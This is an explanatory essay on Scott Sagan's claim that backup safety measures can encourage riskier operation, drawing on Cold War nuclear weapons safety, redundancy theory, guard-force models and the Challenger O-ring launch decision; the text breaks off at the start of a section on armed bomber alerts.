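# Sagan's overcompensation argument: do backup safety measures lead nuclear forces to take more risk?

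## Why did nuclear forces rely on backup safety measures?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that when an organisation adds a backup to a dangerous system, its members may overcompensate by operating the system in riskier ways, and so lose some or all of the protection that the backup gave. He had studied the US nuclear forces of the Cold War, which relied heavily on redundancy, meaning that more than one component, person or procedure could do the same safety job in case one failed. Bombs carried several safety devices in a row, and under the two-person rule, nobody may work on a nuclear weapon without a second qualified person present. The forces duplicated these measures because of what governments asked of the people who kept the weapons.

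### Always and never

A government that owns nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever the proper authority orders their use and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this pair of demands the always/never dilemma. Both demands remain official US doctrine. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason.

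The "always" half of the dilemma placed enormous demands on commanders during the Cold War. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that they had to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any time, even after absorbing a nuclear attack. They had to do this without a serious accident, an accidental detonation or unauthorised use. Sagan concluded that political leaders had asked them "to do the impossible".

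Safety devices can make a weapon less reliable, because a switch that blocks a stray firing signal can also stick and turn the bomb into a dud when the crew means to use it. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the national laboratory that combines the parts of US nuclear weapons into a working system, wanted to fit missile warheads with sensors that would allow arming only after they detected the acceleration or altitude of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by the Sandia engineer Weaver. Getting military approval and funding for such devices routinely took years, and sometimes decades. In *On the Brink*, his 2013 review in The American Scholar of a book on weapons accidents, Sagan wrote that senior Air Force officers and civilians often opposed new safety systems because they feared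 a loss of readiness.

Early bombs needed few safety devices because their nuclear material was kept separate, in a removable capsule that a crew member usually inserted in the bomb bay during flight. Aircraft carrying these weapons crashed or jettisoned them fairly often in the 1950s, but without the capsule a crash could not produce a nuclear explosion. Late in the decade, designers moved to the "sealed pit", a warhead that leaves the factory with its nuclear material already inside. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, lists the advantages: easier maintenance, no delicate insertion in mid-air, and warheads that could be carried on ballistic missiles, where nobody could insert a capsule. The weapons were also readier for use. But designers could no longer prevent a nuclear explosion by keeping the nuclear material out of the bomb. They now relied on switches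 and sensors to keep electrical energy away from the detonators, and they used several because any of them could fail.

### Alert posture

How much those devices had to withstand depended on alert posture, meaning how ready a country keeps its nuclear forces for use. Postures range from keeping weapons in storage to keeping armed bombers in the air, as the United States did until 1968 in a practice called airborne alert.

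Readiness raises accident risk because a bomb on an aircraft hangs beside jet fuel, connects to the aircraft's wiring and can crash with it, while a bomb in a storehouse sits still, far from fuel and electrical power. Weaver describes how the wiring could come close to defeating the safeguards. On many bombs, a small motor moved the main switch from "safe" to "ready" when it received a 28-volt signal from the aircraft. The crew was supposed to send that signal deliberately, but a loose wire or a short circuit in a damaged aircraft could supply the same voltage, and a crew member could knock the control by accident or fiddle with it out of boredom. Each additional flight created another opportunity for such faults.

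An early US military study, which Weaver also cites, estimated the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. For weapons loaded onto planes, it put the odds of an accidental explosion in any decade at one in five for hydrogen bombs and 100 per cent for the older atomic bombs. These estimates can't be compared directly, because the first covers a single weapon's lifetime and the others cover a decade of what seems to be the whole force. The higher figures also look too high, since no US weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Still, it is hard to dispute that weapons were more dangerous on planes than in storage. Only two US weapons accidents spread radioactive material widely, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and Wolfgang points out that both happened during the period of airborne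 alert.

No country is known to fly that kind of alert today, but some missiles are still kept at high readiness. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. They had deployed about 4,012 of these on missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 on high operational alert.

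### The arithmetic of backups

Redundancy appeals to engineers because it makes a system more reliable than its parts. The mathematician John von Neumann set out the idea in 1956, while studying how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. Some backups share the work all the time, like the engines of an airliner, and others stay idle until needed, like an emergency generator.

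If a safeguard fails one time in ten and an equally unreliable one backs it up, an accident gets through only when both fail. If the second fails one time in ten whether or not the first has failed, the chance of both failing is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred. A third such safeguard lowers it to one in a thousand.

The same calculation explains the Army's complaint about extra switches. To fire on purpose, a weapon with two switches in a row needs both to close. If each sticks one time in a hundred, the weapon fails almost two times in a hundred instead of one. In this example, a second switch cuts the risk of accident tenfold but roughly doubles the risk of a dud. Forces could make up for the lost reliability with another kind of redundancy, aiming more weapons than the job required. The US Air Force did this with its missile programmes in the 1950s, treating the whole missile as a part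 that needed a spare.

Backup safety measures also helped weapons designers show that they had met limits that were hard to test directly. In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior US defence official, set the limits that still govern American weapons. Before anyone sends the arming signal, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any single accident. Wolfgang calls systems that reliable "almost impossible to verify", because testing one would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. So designers place two subsystems one after the other, each failing no more than one time in a thousand, and multiply the two probabilities to get one in a million.

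Civil aviation relies on backups in the same way. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators certify aircraft, gives the example of a part with a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. The calculated chance that two such parts both fail is 0.00000001, a ten-thousandfold improvement that nobody has had to demonstrate in a test. Downer argues that redundancy therefore both makes machines more reliable and lets engineers claim levels of reliability that they could never observe.

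That second job depends on the safeguards being independent, which means that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other will fail. If they aren't independent, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first already has*, and that second number can be much larger than the second safeguard's stated failure rate. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, and in one in a hundred of the first safeguard's failures, the same cause also breaks the second. The chance that both fail is then about eleven in a million, which is eleven times the certified figure of one in a million, because of a link that almost nobody would notice.

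A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards, and Downer's cases show that the causes can be ordinary. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup, which ran the same software and shut down milliseconds later. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same staff had serviced all three engines and left the oil seals out of each.

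The safety devices on nuclear weapons could also fail together. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs, one of which had four safety mechanisms. As the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote in a 1969 memo, the breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the four, and a single low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives. Multiplying the four devices' small failure probabilities would have been a poor way to estimate the risk that night, because one accident tested all four at once.

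Designers know this, so they try to make backups differ. Each modern US weapon carries two "stronglinks", switches that let a firing signal through only after receiving a particular coded pattern, which is different for each switch. Weaver says that multiplying failure probabilities is legitimate only if the subsystems fail independently, and that this gets harder to achieve as designs grow more complex. Downer reports experiments in which varied designs proved safer than identical copies but less safe than they would be if they failed independently. Engineers cannot simply measure the shortfall, because they would have to test how often two very reliable parts fail together, and that runs into the same limit on testing that led them to multiply probabilities.

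### Two theories of accidents

The bigger question was whether organisations could manage such systems safely at all, and by the late 1980s scholars had given two opposed answers.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however good the staff, in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads to others too fast for anyone to step in. If the consequences of an accident in such a system would be catastrophic enough, he thought society should not build it. He particularly distrusted redundancy. According to the summary in *Beyond Normal Accidents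 and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), he objected that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor in Michigan, whose core partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke loose and blocked the coolant.

High reliability theory began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, partly as a reply to studies that expected most organisations of this kind to fail spectacularly at some point. Its founders, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, mention these studies at the start of *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, none of which had failed in this way. Roberts's later account of the project, *Advancing Organizational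 Reliability*, lists the habits that seemed to explain their good records, including constant training, deference to whoever knows most in an emergency, and built-in redundancy. On the carriers, for instance, a second crew member watches what the first one does. In a passage that appears in the essay *High reliability organizations*, Sagan generously describes the theory's underlying assumption as the belief that a well-designed organisation can make up for people's known weaknesses, even though people are not perfectly rational.

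The two camps disagree most directly about redundancy, which one recommends and the other warns against. Both accept that the probabilities of failure multiply when backups are independent. They disagree about whether backups in a real organisation stay independent, and whether people behave the same way once the backups are in place.

Both theories have weak points. Roberts concedes that most high reliability research still begins by choosing organisations that the researchers already think are reliable, which makes it hard to know whether organisations that failed had the same habits. Dulac and colleagues add that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they usually have time to correct a mistake. They also argue that Perrow reached his pessimistic conclusion by treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers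 can often remove a hazard or simplify the system.

### Sagan's test

Sagan came to this dispute with some inside knowledge. He had taught at Harvard and served in the Pentagon as special assistant to the director of the Organization of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to *Scott D. Sagan*, the biography published by CISAC, his research centre at Stanford. He saw that nuclear weapons were an unusually hard test for Perrow's side, because the technology was the most dangerous in existence and its safety record looked superb.

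For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched declassified archives to explain that record. After setting out the two theories, he examined nuclear operations and warning systems during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the Thule bomber crash, and how well the military learned from its mistakes. He found more close calls than the public had known about. He attributed them to limits that all organisations share rather than to incompetence, and wrote that the commands had done worse than people believed but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. By the end he leaned towards Perrow's view. In a 2004 article, he argued that redundancy can add complexity that causes new faults, lead each person to leave the checking to someone else, and encourage an organisation to take greater risks.

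## What exactly did Sagan claim?

Sagan set out the argument most fully in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article in the journal Risk Analysis about security guards. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, US authorities rushed to post more guards at nuclear sites, and experts told Congress that the sites needed still more. Sagan warned that extra guards could make power plants, weapons facilities and storage sites less secure. He could see why officials wanted them, since leaders have to show the public that they are doing something after a disaster, even when nobody is sure what went wrong.

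Sagan gave three reasons to doubt that adding guards always makes a site safer: common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation. Guards are a form of redundancy, since one may stop an intruder whom another has missed, and each extra guard would make a site safer if guards failed independently of each other. Sagan thought his three reasons applied to backups in general.

### Failures that spread, and guards who slacken

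Sagan illustrated common-mode failure with a jet airliner, an example that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An additional engine can keep the plane in the air if the others stop, but it is also one more engine that can explode or catch fire and destroy the rest. He assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures spread in this way.

If each engine fails on one flight in a hundred, which is far more often than real engines do, 1,000 of every 100,000 flights with a single engine end in disaster. A second engine lowers the number to about 802, but a third raises it to about 1,195, which is worse than having no backup. With two engines, nearly all the remaining disasters come from failures that spread, and a third engine adds more of those. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead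 of three or more.

In a guard force, the equivalent of an engine fire is an insider, a guard who secretly works for the attackers. If each recruit has a one per cent chance of being an insider, a force of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty has about an 18 per cent chance. Sagan later gave a real case in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, her security staff brought in more guards. As Sagan tells it, one of the new guards was a cousin of Beant Singh, a bodyguard she particularly trusted. The two men arranged to be on duty together and shot her.

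Social shirking depends on people knowing that others share their task. A guard with nineteen colleagues on duty may watch less carefully than one who is alone, whereas an aircraft engine doesn't run worse because there is another one on the far wing. Sagan thought that engineers had missed this because they took redundancy theory from machines and applied it to organisations without adjusting it.

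Sagan illustrated the damage that shirking could do with a simple model, which Bunn (2004) describes in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. A lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If effectiveness means the chance that a guard stops an attack, and one success is enough, then two guards stop 84 per cent of attacks, three stop 83 per cent, four stop 76 per cent, five stop 56 per cent, and six stop none. Sagan assumed these numbers, and Bunn points out that there were no public data on how much real guards slacken.

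### How overcompensation works

Overcompensation happens when people take more risks with a system because they think it is safer. Sagan observed that most organisations face pressure to produce as well as pressure to be safe. If better safety leads people into inherently risky behaviour, such as driving faster, flying higher or producing more nuclear energy, he wrote, the expected gain in reliability "could be reduced or even eliminated".

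Suppose a company that runs a nuclear plant doubles its guard force. Its managers now think an attack is less likely to succeed, so they do something profitable that they had long wanted to do but had thought too dangerous, such as opening a second plant in a more exposed place. Terrorists now have two targets. Even if the new guards are as good as the managers hoped, the added exposure cancels some of the protection the company paid for, and perhaps all of it.

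For overcompensation to occur, a safeguard must lower the risk that people *perceive*, so that an advantageous but riskier practice looks acceptable. People must then adopt that practice, and the added risk must offset some of the added protection.

The argument depends on perceived safety, so managers who don't trust a safeguard won't take more risk because of it, however good it is. But a useless safeguard that everyone trusts is worse than none, because it encourages risk and gives no protection. In another reply to Sagan, *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004), the psychologist John Carroll argued that the feeling of safety redundancy creates matters more than its other effects.

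The step from perceived safety to riskier practice is the hardest to prove in a real case. Organisations take risks for many reasons, including money, deadlines and rivalry, and they often add safeguards because they already plan to do something dangerous. If the company in the example had intended to build its second plant anyway, the guards didn't cause the extra risk. To show overcompensation, a historian needs evidence that the people in charge would have held back without the safeguard.

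Sagan leaves open whether the people involved are making a mistake. In his longest example, the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, they are mistaken. He compares the officials who approved it to drivers who wrongly believe that safety devices let them drive in more dangerous conditions at no extra risk. But a manager could understand the danger and decide that the added protection makes it acceptable. Both cases would fit his general statement, since in each the organisation takes a risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

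The name "overcompensation" can also mislead, because it suggests that riskier behaviour always outweighs the safety gained. Sagan's general claim is weaker. The offset, meaning the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that riskier behaviour cancels, might be 30 per cent, and the safeguard would still be well worth having. At 100 per cent, the organisation is as unsafe as it was before. The safeguard makes things worse only if the offset exceeds 100 per cent, a possibility Sagan raised in his subtitle, *Why More Nuclear Security Forces May Produce Less Nuclear Security*.

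### Telling the mechanisms apart

One extra backup can set off all three mechanisms at once, so it helps to ask a separate question about each.

A common-mode failure can cause an accident even if everyone goes on behaving as before. For example, an insider among the new guards can open the gate while all his colleagues do their jobs properly. In shirking, people check less carefully because others are checking too. In overcompensation, people attempt something they would otherwise have avoided, or do more of it.

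Guards do the shirking, while overcompensation is usually the work of whoever decides how to run the site. Evidence of shirking would be a fall in the number of intruders each guard catches in tests, and evidence of overcompensation would be a rise in the number of plants, flights or weapons in use.

Shirking also requires backups that are aware of each other, whereas overcompensation can occur with any safeguard that people rely on. A driver can respond to better brakes by speeding, for example. This matters for nuclear weapons because many of their safeguards are switches. Switches can't shirk, but a commander who knows that a bomb has a backup switch might agree to fly it more often.

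In practice, it can be hard to tell greater risk-taking from inattention. A driver who trusts the brakes may drive faster and also pay less attention to the road, and it could be impossible to say afterwards which caused a crash.

### The aspirin caps

The research Sagan cites in his general account of overcompensation is about medicine bottles. He says that laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. The example fits his argument because the cap and the cabinet are both barriers between a child and the pills, and once parents had the cap, they stopped using the less convenient cabinet.

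His source was probably the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who published a study of the US packaging rules in 1984. Viscusi found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings that he could credit to the caps, and a rise in poisonings from other painkillers. He suggested that the caps had lulled parents into a false sense of security. If Sagan had this study in mind, he overstated it. For aspirin, the caps' benefit seemed to be offset by around 100 per cent, whereas Sagan describes an increase in poisonings.

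Part of the effect may not be overcompensation either. Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, not because they had come to think the pills were safer. A bottle with no cap on would be dangerous wherever they kept it.

The finding hasn't held up well for aspirin. In 2002 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that child-resistant packaging had cut the aspirin death rate among young children by about a third. If he is right, the caps saved lives overall, though some parents may well have become careless, as Viscusi and Sagan thought. In that case, the example is poor evidence that safeguards do more harm than good.

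### What Sagan concluded about guards

Sagan warned against treating larger guard forces as an easy solution for nuclear plants. Bunn, who agreed with much of this warning, stresses that Sagan never recommended against larger forces. In the 2017 panel discussion, Sagan called their exchange "more theoretical" and said it had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats.

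A later simulation shows how Sagan's three mechanisms might work together. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a simple model of a country with two risky facilities that need ten guards and have only eight. Managers hire guards to close the gap they perceive, but their perceptions lag behind reality by several months. To represent overcompensation, he assumed that managers who think security is adequate increase the number of facilities by about 15 per cent a year and run the existing ones harder. If they see a large enough gap in security, they open no new facilities and cut back operations.

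Of the three problems, only insiders quickly made security worse in this model. Shirking wasted guards but did not make the policy backfire, although it worsened the damage from insiders. With overcompensation alone, the numbers of guards and facilities grew together while security stayed around the desired level. Overcompensation also reduced the harm from insiders, because managers scaled back operations when they noticed trouble.

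That result depends partly on how Ghaffarzadegan measured security, so it is weaker evidence against Sagan's third mechanism than it seems. He divided the strength of the guard force by the strength that the facilities needed. By that measure, two plants with ten guards in total are as secure as four plants with twenty, although the four plants give terrorists twice as many targets. The measure therefore leaves out the extra exposure, which is the point of Sagan's argument.

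When he ran the model for longer, overcompensation did eventually reduce security, however weak the terrorists were at the start. Weaker terrorists only delayed the fall. He attributes this to managers adding facilities until the threat matters again, which uses up even a comfortable initial margin of safety. The model illustrates well how the mechanism could work over several years, but it can't show whether real managers behave this way, because he chose the rates himself.

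### From guards to nuclear weapons

Perrow argued before Sagan that backups encourage risk-taking, and Sagan included the point in a table contrasting the two theories of accidents in *The Limits of Safety*. By 2004 he was treating it as a separate problem, and he had named it and explained how it works. The abstract of his 2004 article presents its points about how redundancy can backfire as new arguments that extend normal accident theory.

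The 1993 book is mostly about other problems, but one of its cases involves a backup on an armed bomber. Geoff Forden of MIT retells it in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), an Arms Control Wonk blog post with the same title as Sagan's article. The US early-warning radar at Thule was an obvious first target for a Soviet attack, so the Air Force kept a B-52 circling above it. If the radar went silent, the crew could say whether the base had been destroyed or a communications link had merely failed. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the base, the radar could have gone silent with no crew able to explain why, and commanders might have concluded that a war had begun.

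This was a failure of independence, because the backup could have destroyed the thing it was meant to check even if its presence had not led anyone to take more risk.

Riskier operation doesn't seem to have been central to the book's conclusions either. Lecture slides from Unesp, a Brazilian university, list four reasons why Sagan ended up more pessimistic than Perrow: the dark side of military discipline, conflicts of interest, obstacles to learning, and the difficulty of measuring safety.

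Sagan came closest to applying overcompensation to nuclear weapons when he wrote in the 1990s about countries that had recently acquired them. He thought the United States might share some safety technology with them, provided the technology didn't also make their forces readier for use. But he warned that a broad effort to make their weapons safer could be "highly counterproductive" if it made their leaders too confident about how they could operate them. He was making a prediction about other governments and did not claim that this had already happened in the United States.

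Sagan's article about guards doesn't show that this happened in the American nuclear forces he described in his book. One could reasonably apply the article's mechanism to those forces and infer that better switches and sensors persuaded commanders to keep armed bombers in the air, or to deploy more weapons than they otherwise would have. But that inference needs evidence that commanders knew about the safety devices, trusted them, and accepted more dangerous operations because of them.

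## Was the Challenger launch an example?

Sagan's most detailed case of overcompensation is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. His account can be checked against testimony that the people who decided to launch gave within weeks to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission. The testimony strongly supports his account of what the managers believed, but gives weaker support to his claim that they launched because of that belief.

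### Two rubber rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in Utah and sent them by rail in segments, which workers stacked at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Where two segments met, a tongue on the upper one fitted into a groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster to close the gap in the joint. Designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it almost at once. If hot gas leaked past that ring, they expected the same pressure to push the secondary ring into place.

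Tests in 1977 showed a flaw in this plan. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, the booster's walls bulged under pressure and bent the two halves of the joint apart. The rings then had to spring outwards to keep touching the metal, so the secondary ring was a dependable backup only briefly. In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal during the next 160, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that.

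Cold made this worse, because cold rubber springs back slowly. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint would open. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

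Cold therefore weakened the backup by stiffening the secondary ring and by slowing the primary ring, so a leak could come later, when the joint had opened further. The primary ring was especially vulnerable because it had to cross its groove before it could seal. Workers tested the joint before each launch by forcing air between the rings, which pushed the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove and the secondary ring to the right side.

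In the coldest launch before the Challenger disaster, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas got past primary O-rings on both boosters, and heat reached a secondary O-ring for the first time. For Challenger, forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F at launch.

### The teleconference

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA officials at Kennedy and at Marshall, the centre in Alabama that managed the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who worked on the seals, warned that cold could delay the primary ring's sealing until the secondary ring "may not be capable of being pressurized". Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

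NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past primary rings on a flight at 75°F. When asked to put numbers on his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

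Hardy also argued that the secondary ring was in position to seal if gas got past the primary. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately. Before they left the line, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, asked them to consider Hardy's point, which Hardy took as support for launching. McDonald later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had made "a good news-bad news comment", meaning that the secondary ring was on the right side of its groove but cold was bad for both rings. He said he had agreed with the recommendation to wait.

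The five-minute discussion lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers settled on two reasons for launching: the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not.

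At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. The next morning hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

### Pressure, habit or trust in the backup?

Sagan offered his account as an alternative to two others, one attributing the launch decision to production pressure and the other to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

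Blaming production pressure means showing that managers knew the launch had become more dangerous and went ahead for the sake of the schedule or the contract. There is some evidence of this. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy accepted that he might have complained about having to wait until April to launch, but Mason testified that such remarks made little difference to him. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, said they had not known about Thiokol's objection, so they could not have overruled it to keep to the schedule.

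In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan himself objects that everyone knew cold could stiffen the rings and that they examined the problem that night under NASA's existing safety rules. This is a good reply to the claim that officials knowingly broke the rules, but a weaker one to the idea that a contractor with an unhappy customer became more willing to accept reassuring arguments, which could happen without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk.

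Vaughan's explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) puts more weight on habit. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat damaged seals as normal, and that on the night before the launch they followed their usual procedures for deciding which risks to accept. The earlier flights fit her account well. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that 0.053 inches of a primary ring had burned away, and NASA kept flying the shuttle. Engineers later calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and showed in a test that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Then a flight in April 1985 came back with 0.171 inches gone from a primary ring in a nozzle joint, lower on the booster. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights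 in a row.

*The Challenger Accident* also gives an account close to Vaughan's. It criticises the Commission for oversimplifying and argues that Marshall's managers had studied the joint carefully and sincerely thought it safe. It relies heavily on those managers' recollections, so it may be too generous to them, but documents from before the accident also record their belief that the joint was safe.

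The usual procedure seems to have broken down that night, which is a difficulty for Vaughan's account. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly and Lund both testified that this time they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Lund said "the roles kind of switched". But in Mulloy's view, Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

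Better analysis might have helped the engineers. The managers compared temperatures only for flights on which rings had been damaged, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident included the undamaged flights and found a clear pattern. Rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above.

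Sagan thought Vaughan had not explained why people followed the rules so readily. He asked why nobody pressed harder to wait until the afternoon, when it would be warmer. McDonald did suggest a late-afternoon launch, at 48 to 50°F, but NASA officials told him they had already rejected the idea because of conditions at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

Sagan's explanation requires evidence that the managers trusted the secondary ring and would otherwise have kept to the recommendation to wait. The evidence that they trusted it is very good, because this trust was one of the two reasons they gave. Sagan quotes a Thiokol manager who recalled asking what would happen if the engineers were right about the primary ring: "And the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat". The page numbers in Sagan's article suggest that he took this quotation from Vaughan's book, so both were probably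 explaining the same evidence. Mulloy also reasoned that if cold disabled the primary ring, the joint would still have one working seal.

Sagan goes too far, though, when he writes that the decision makers failed to consider that cold might weaken both rings. Boisjoly had raised this danger on the call, and the managers heard his warning but didn't accept it. The essay *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) describes the engineers' worries about both seals as rigorous and based on data from earlier flights.

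### Would they have launched without a backup?

The launch might still have gone ahead if everyone on the call had believed that the joint had only one ring. The Titan III, the Air Force rocket on which Thiokol modelled its booster, had one O-ring in each joint, and by 1984 more than a thousand of its joints had flown without a failure. Thiokol's managers also argued that the primary ring could lose a lot of rubber and still seal. Lund, whose change of mind mattered most, explained it to the Commission mainly by saying that the burden of proof had been reversed. He said his team "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

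But the argument about lost rubber didn't address the engineers' worst fear, which was that a cold primary ring might not seal at all. A primary ring had already failed to seal in the nozzle joint in April 1985. It lost more rubber than in any of Thiokol's tests of damaged rings, and only the secondary ring saved the joint. Without a backup, the managers would have had to say that a failure of the primary ring would kill the crew, and that they were confident the ring would seal at a temperature far below any they had flown in. It is hard to imagine Lund agreeing to that. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so a firm refusal would probably have stopped the launch.

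Belief in the backup was probably necessary for the decision, though not sufficient. But the managers may have already decided to give way and then used the secondary ring to justify it. Their testimony can't settle this, because they gave it after the accident, when they had a strong reason to show that they had relied on engineering.

The earlier flights are better evidence for Sagan, because some of the documents were written before anyone needed an excuse. After hot gas damaged rings on the cold flight of January 1985, the summary for NASA's top-level review called the danger an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy". Even Boisjoly had relied on the secondary ring. He testified that its ability to seal in the first 170 milliseconds was his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. This suggests that people became used to damaged primary rings partly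 because they thought there was a good ring behind them, in which case Vaughan and Sagan could both be right.

### A backup that NASA had officially written off

Sagan says that the two rings "were listed as redundant safety components", but this had been untrue for more than three years by the night of the teleconference. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. NASA admitted in the same document that nobody could verify the backup once the booster reached about 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. On 17 December 1982 Marshall removed the R from the rating, so the joint was no longer listed as having a backup.

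Shuttle rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so NASA now needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. He denied that the launch was the reason.

NASA had formally agreed to fly with a joint that might have only one working O-ring, and a Thiokol engineer had written a justification for doing so. This weakens Sagan's account, because if managers believed the joint's new rating, trust in a backup ring could not have been why they launched Challenger.

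Most of them didn't take it literally, because they thought the secondary ring would fail only if a joint combined the worst permitted dimensions of every part. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme when NASA approved the waiver, testified that he had assumed there would be two seals most of the time. McDonald did not learn of the change until August 1985. He then had the records checked and found only one joint, on the fourth flight, with dimensions that bad. None of these calculations accounted for cold. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, both Thiokol and Marshall kept relying on the secondary ring long after the official change.

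Overcompensation depends on what people believe, so the reclassification supports Sagan's argument more than it weakens it. Managers accepted risk because of a safeguard that, according to their own paperwork, they should not have counted on.

The second ring also did harm unrelated to anyone's confidence in it. In 1973 the NASA officials who chose Thiokol had praised the double rings, and the port for testing them, as an innovation that increased reliability. But fitting another ring required a longer tongue on the joint, which made it bend more under pressure than the Titan's. The leak test, which needed two rings to hold air between them, could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. During the first nine flights, when workers tested at lower pressures, inspectors found damage in only one of the joints between segments. After NASA raised the standard test pressure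 for those joints to 200 pounds per square inch in 1984, more than half the flights had such damage, and this would have happened even if managers had refused to launch in the cold.

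## Did safety devices make it acceptable to fly armed bombers around the clock?

The best place to look for overcompensation in the nuclear forces is the secret papers in which officers gave their reasons for keeping nuclear bombers in the air. They wrote these papers before the decision was made, for people who could refuse, whereas the managers who approved the Challenger launch explained their decision after seven people had died.

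### What the sealed pit gave up

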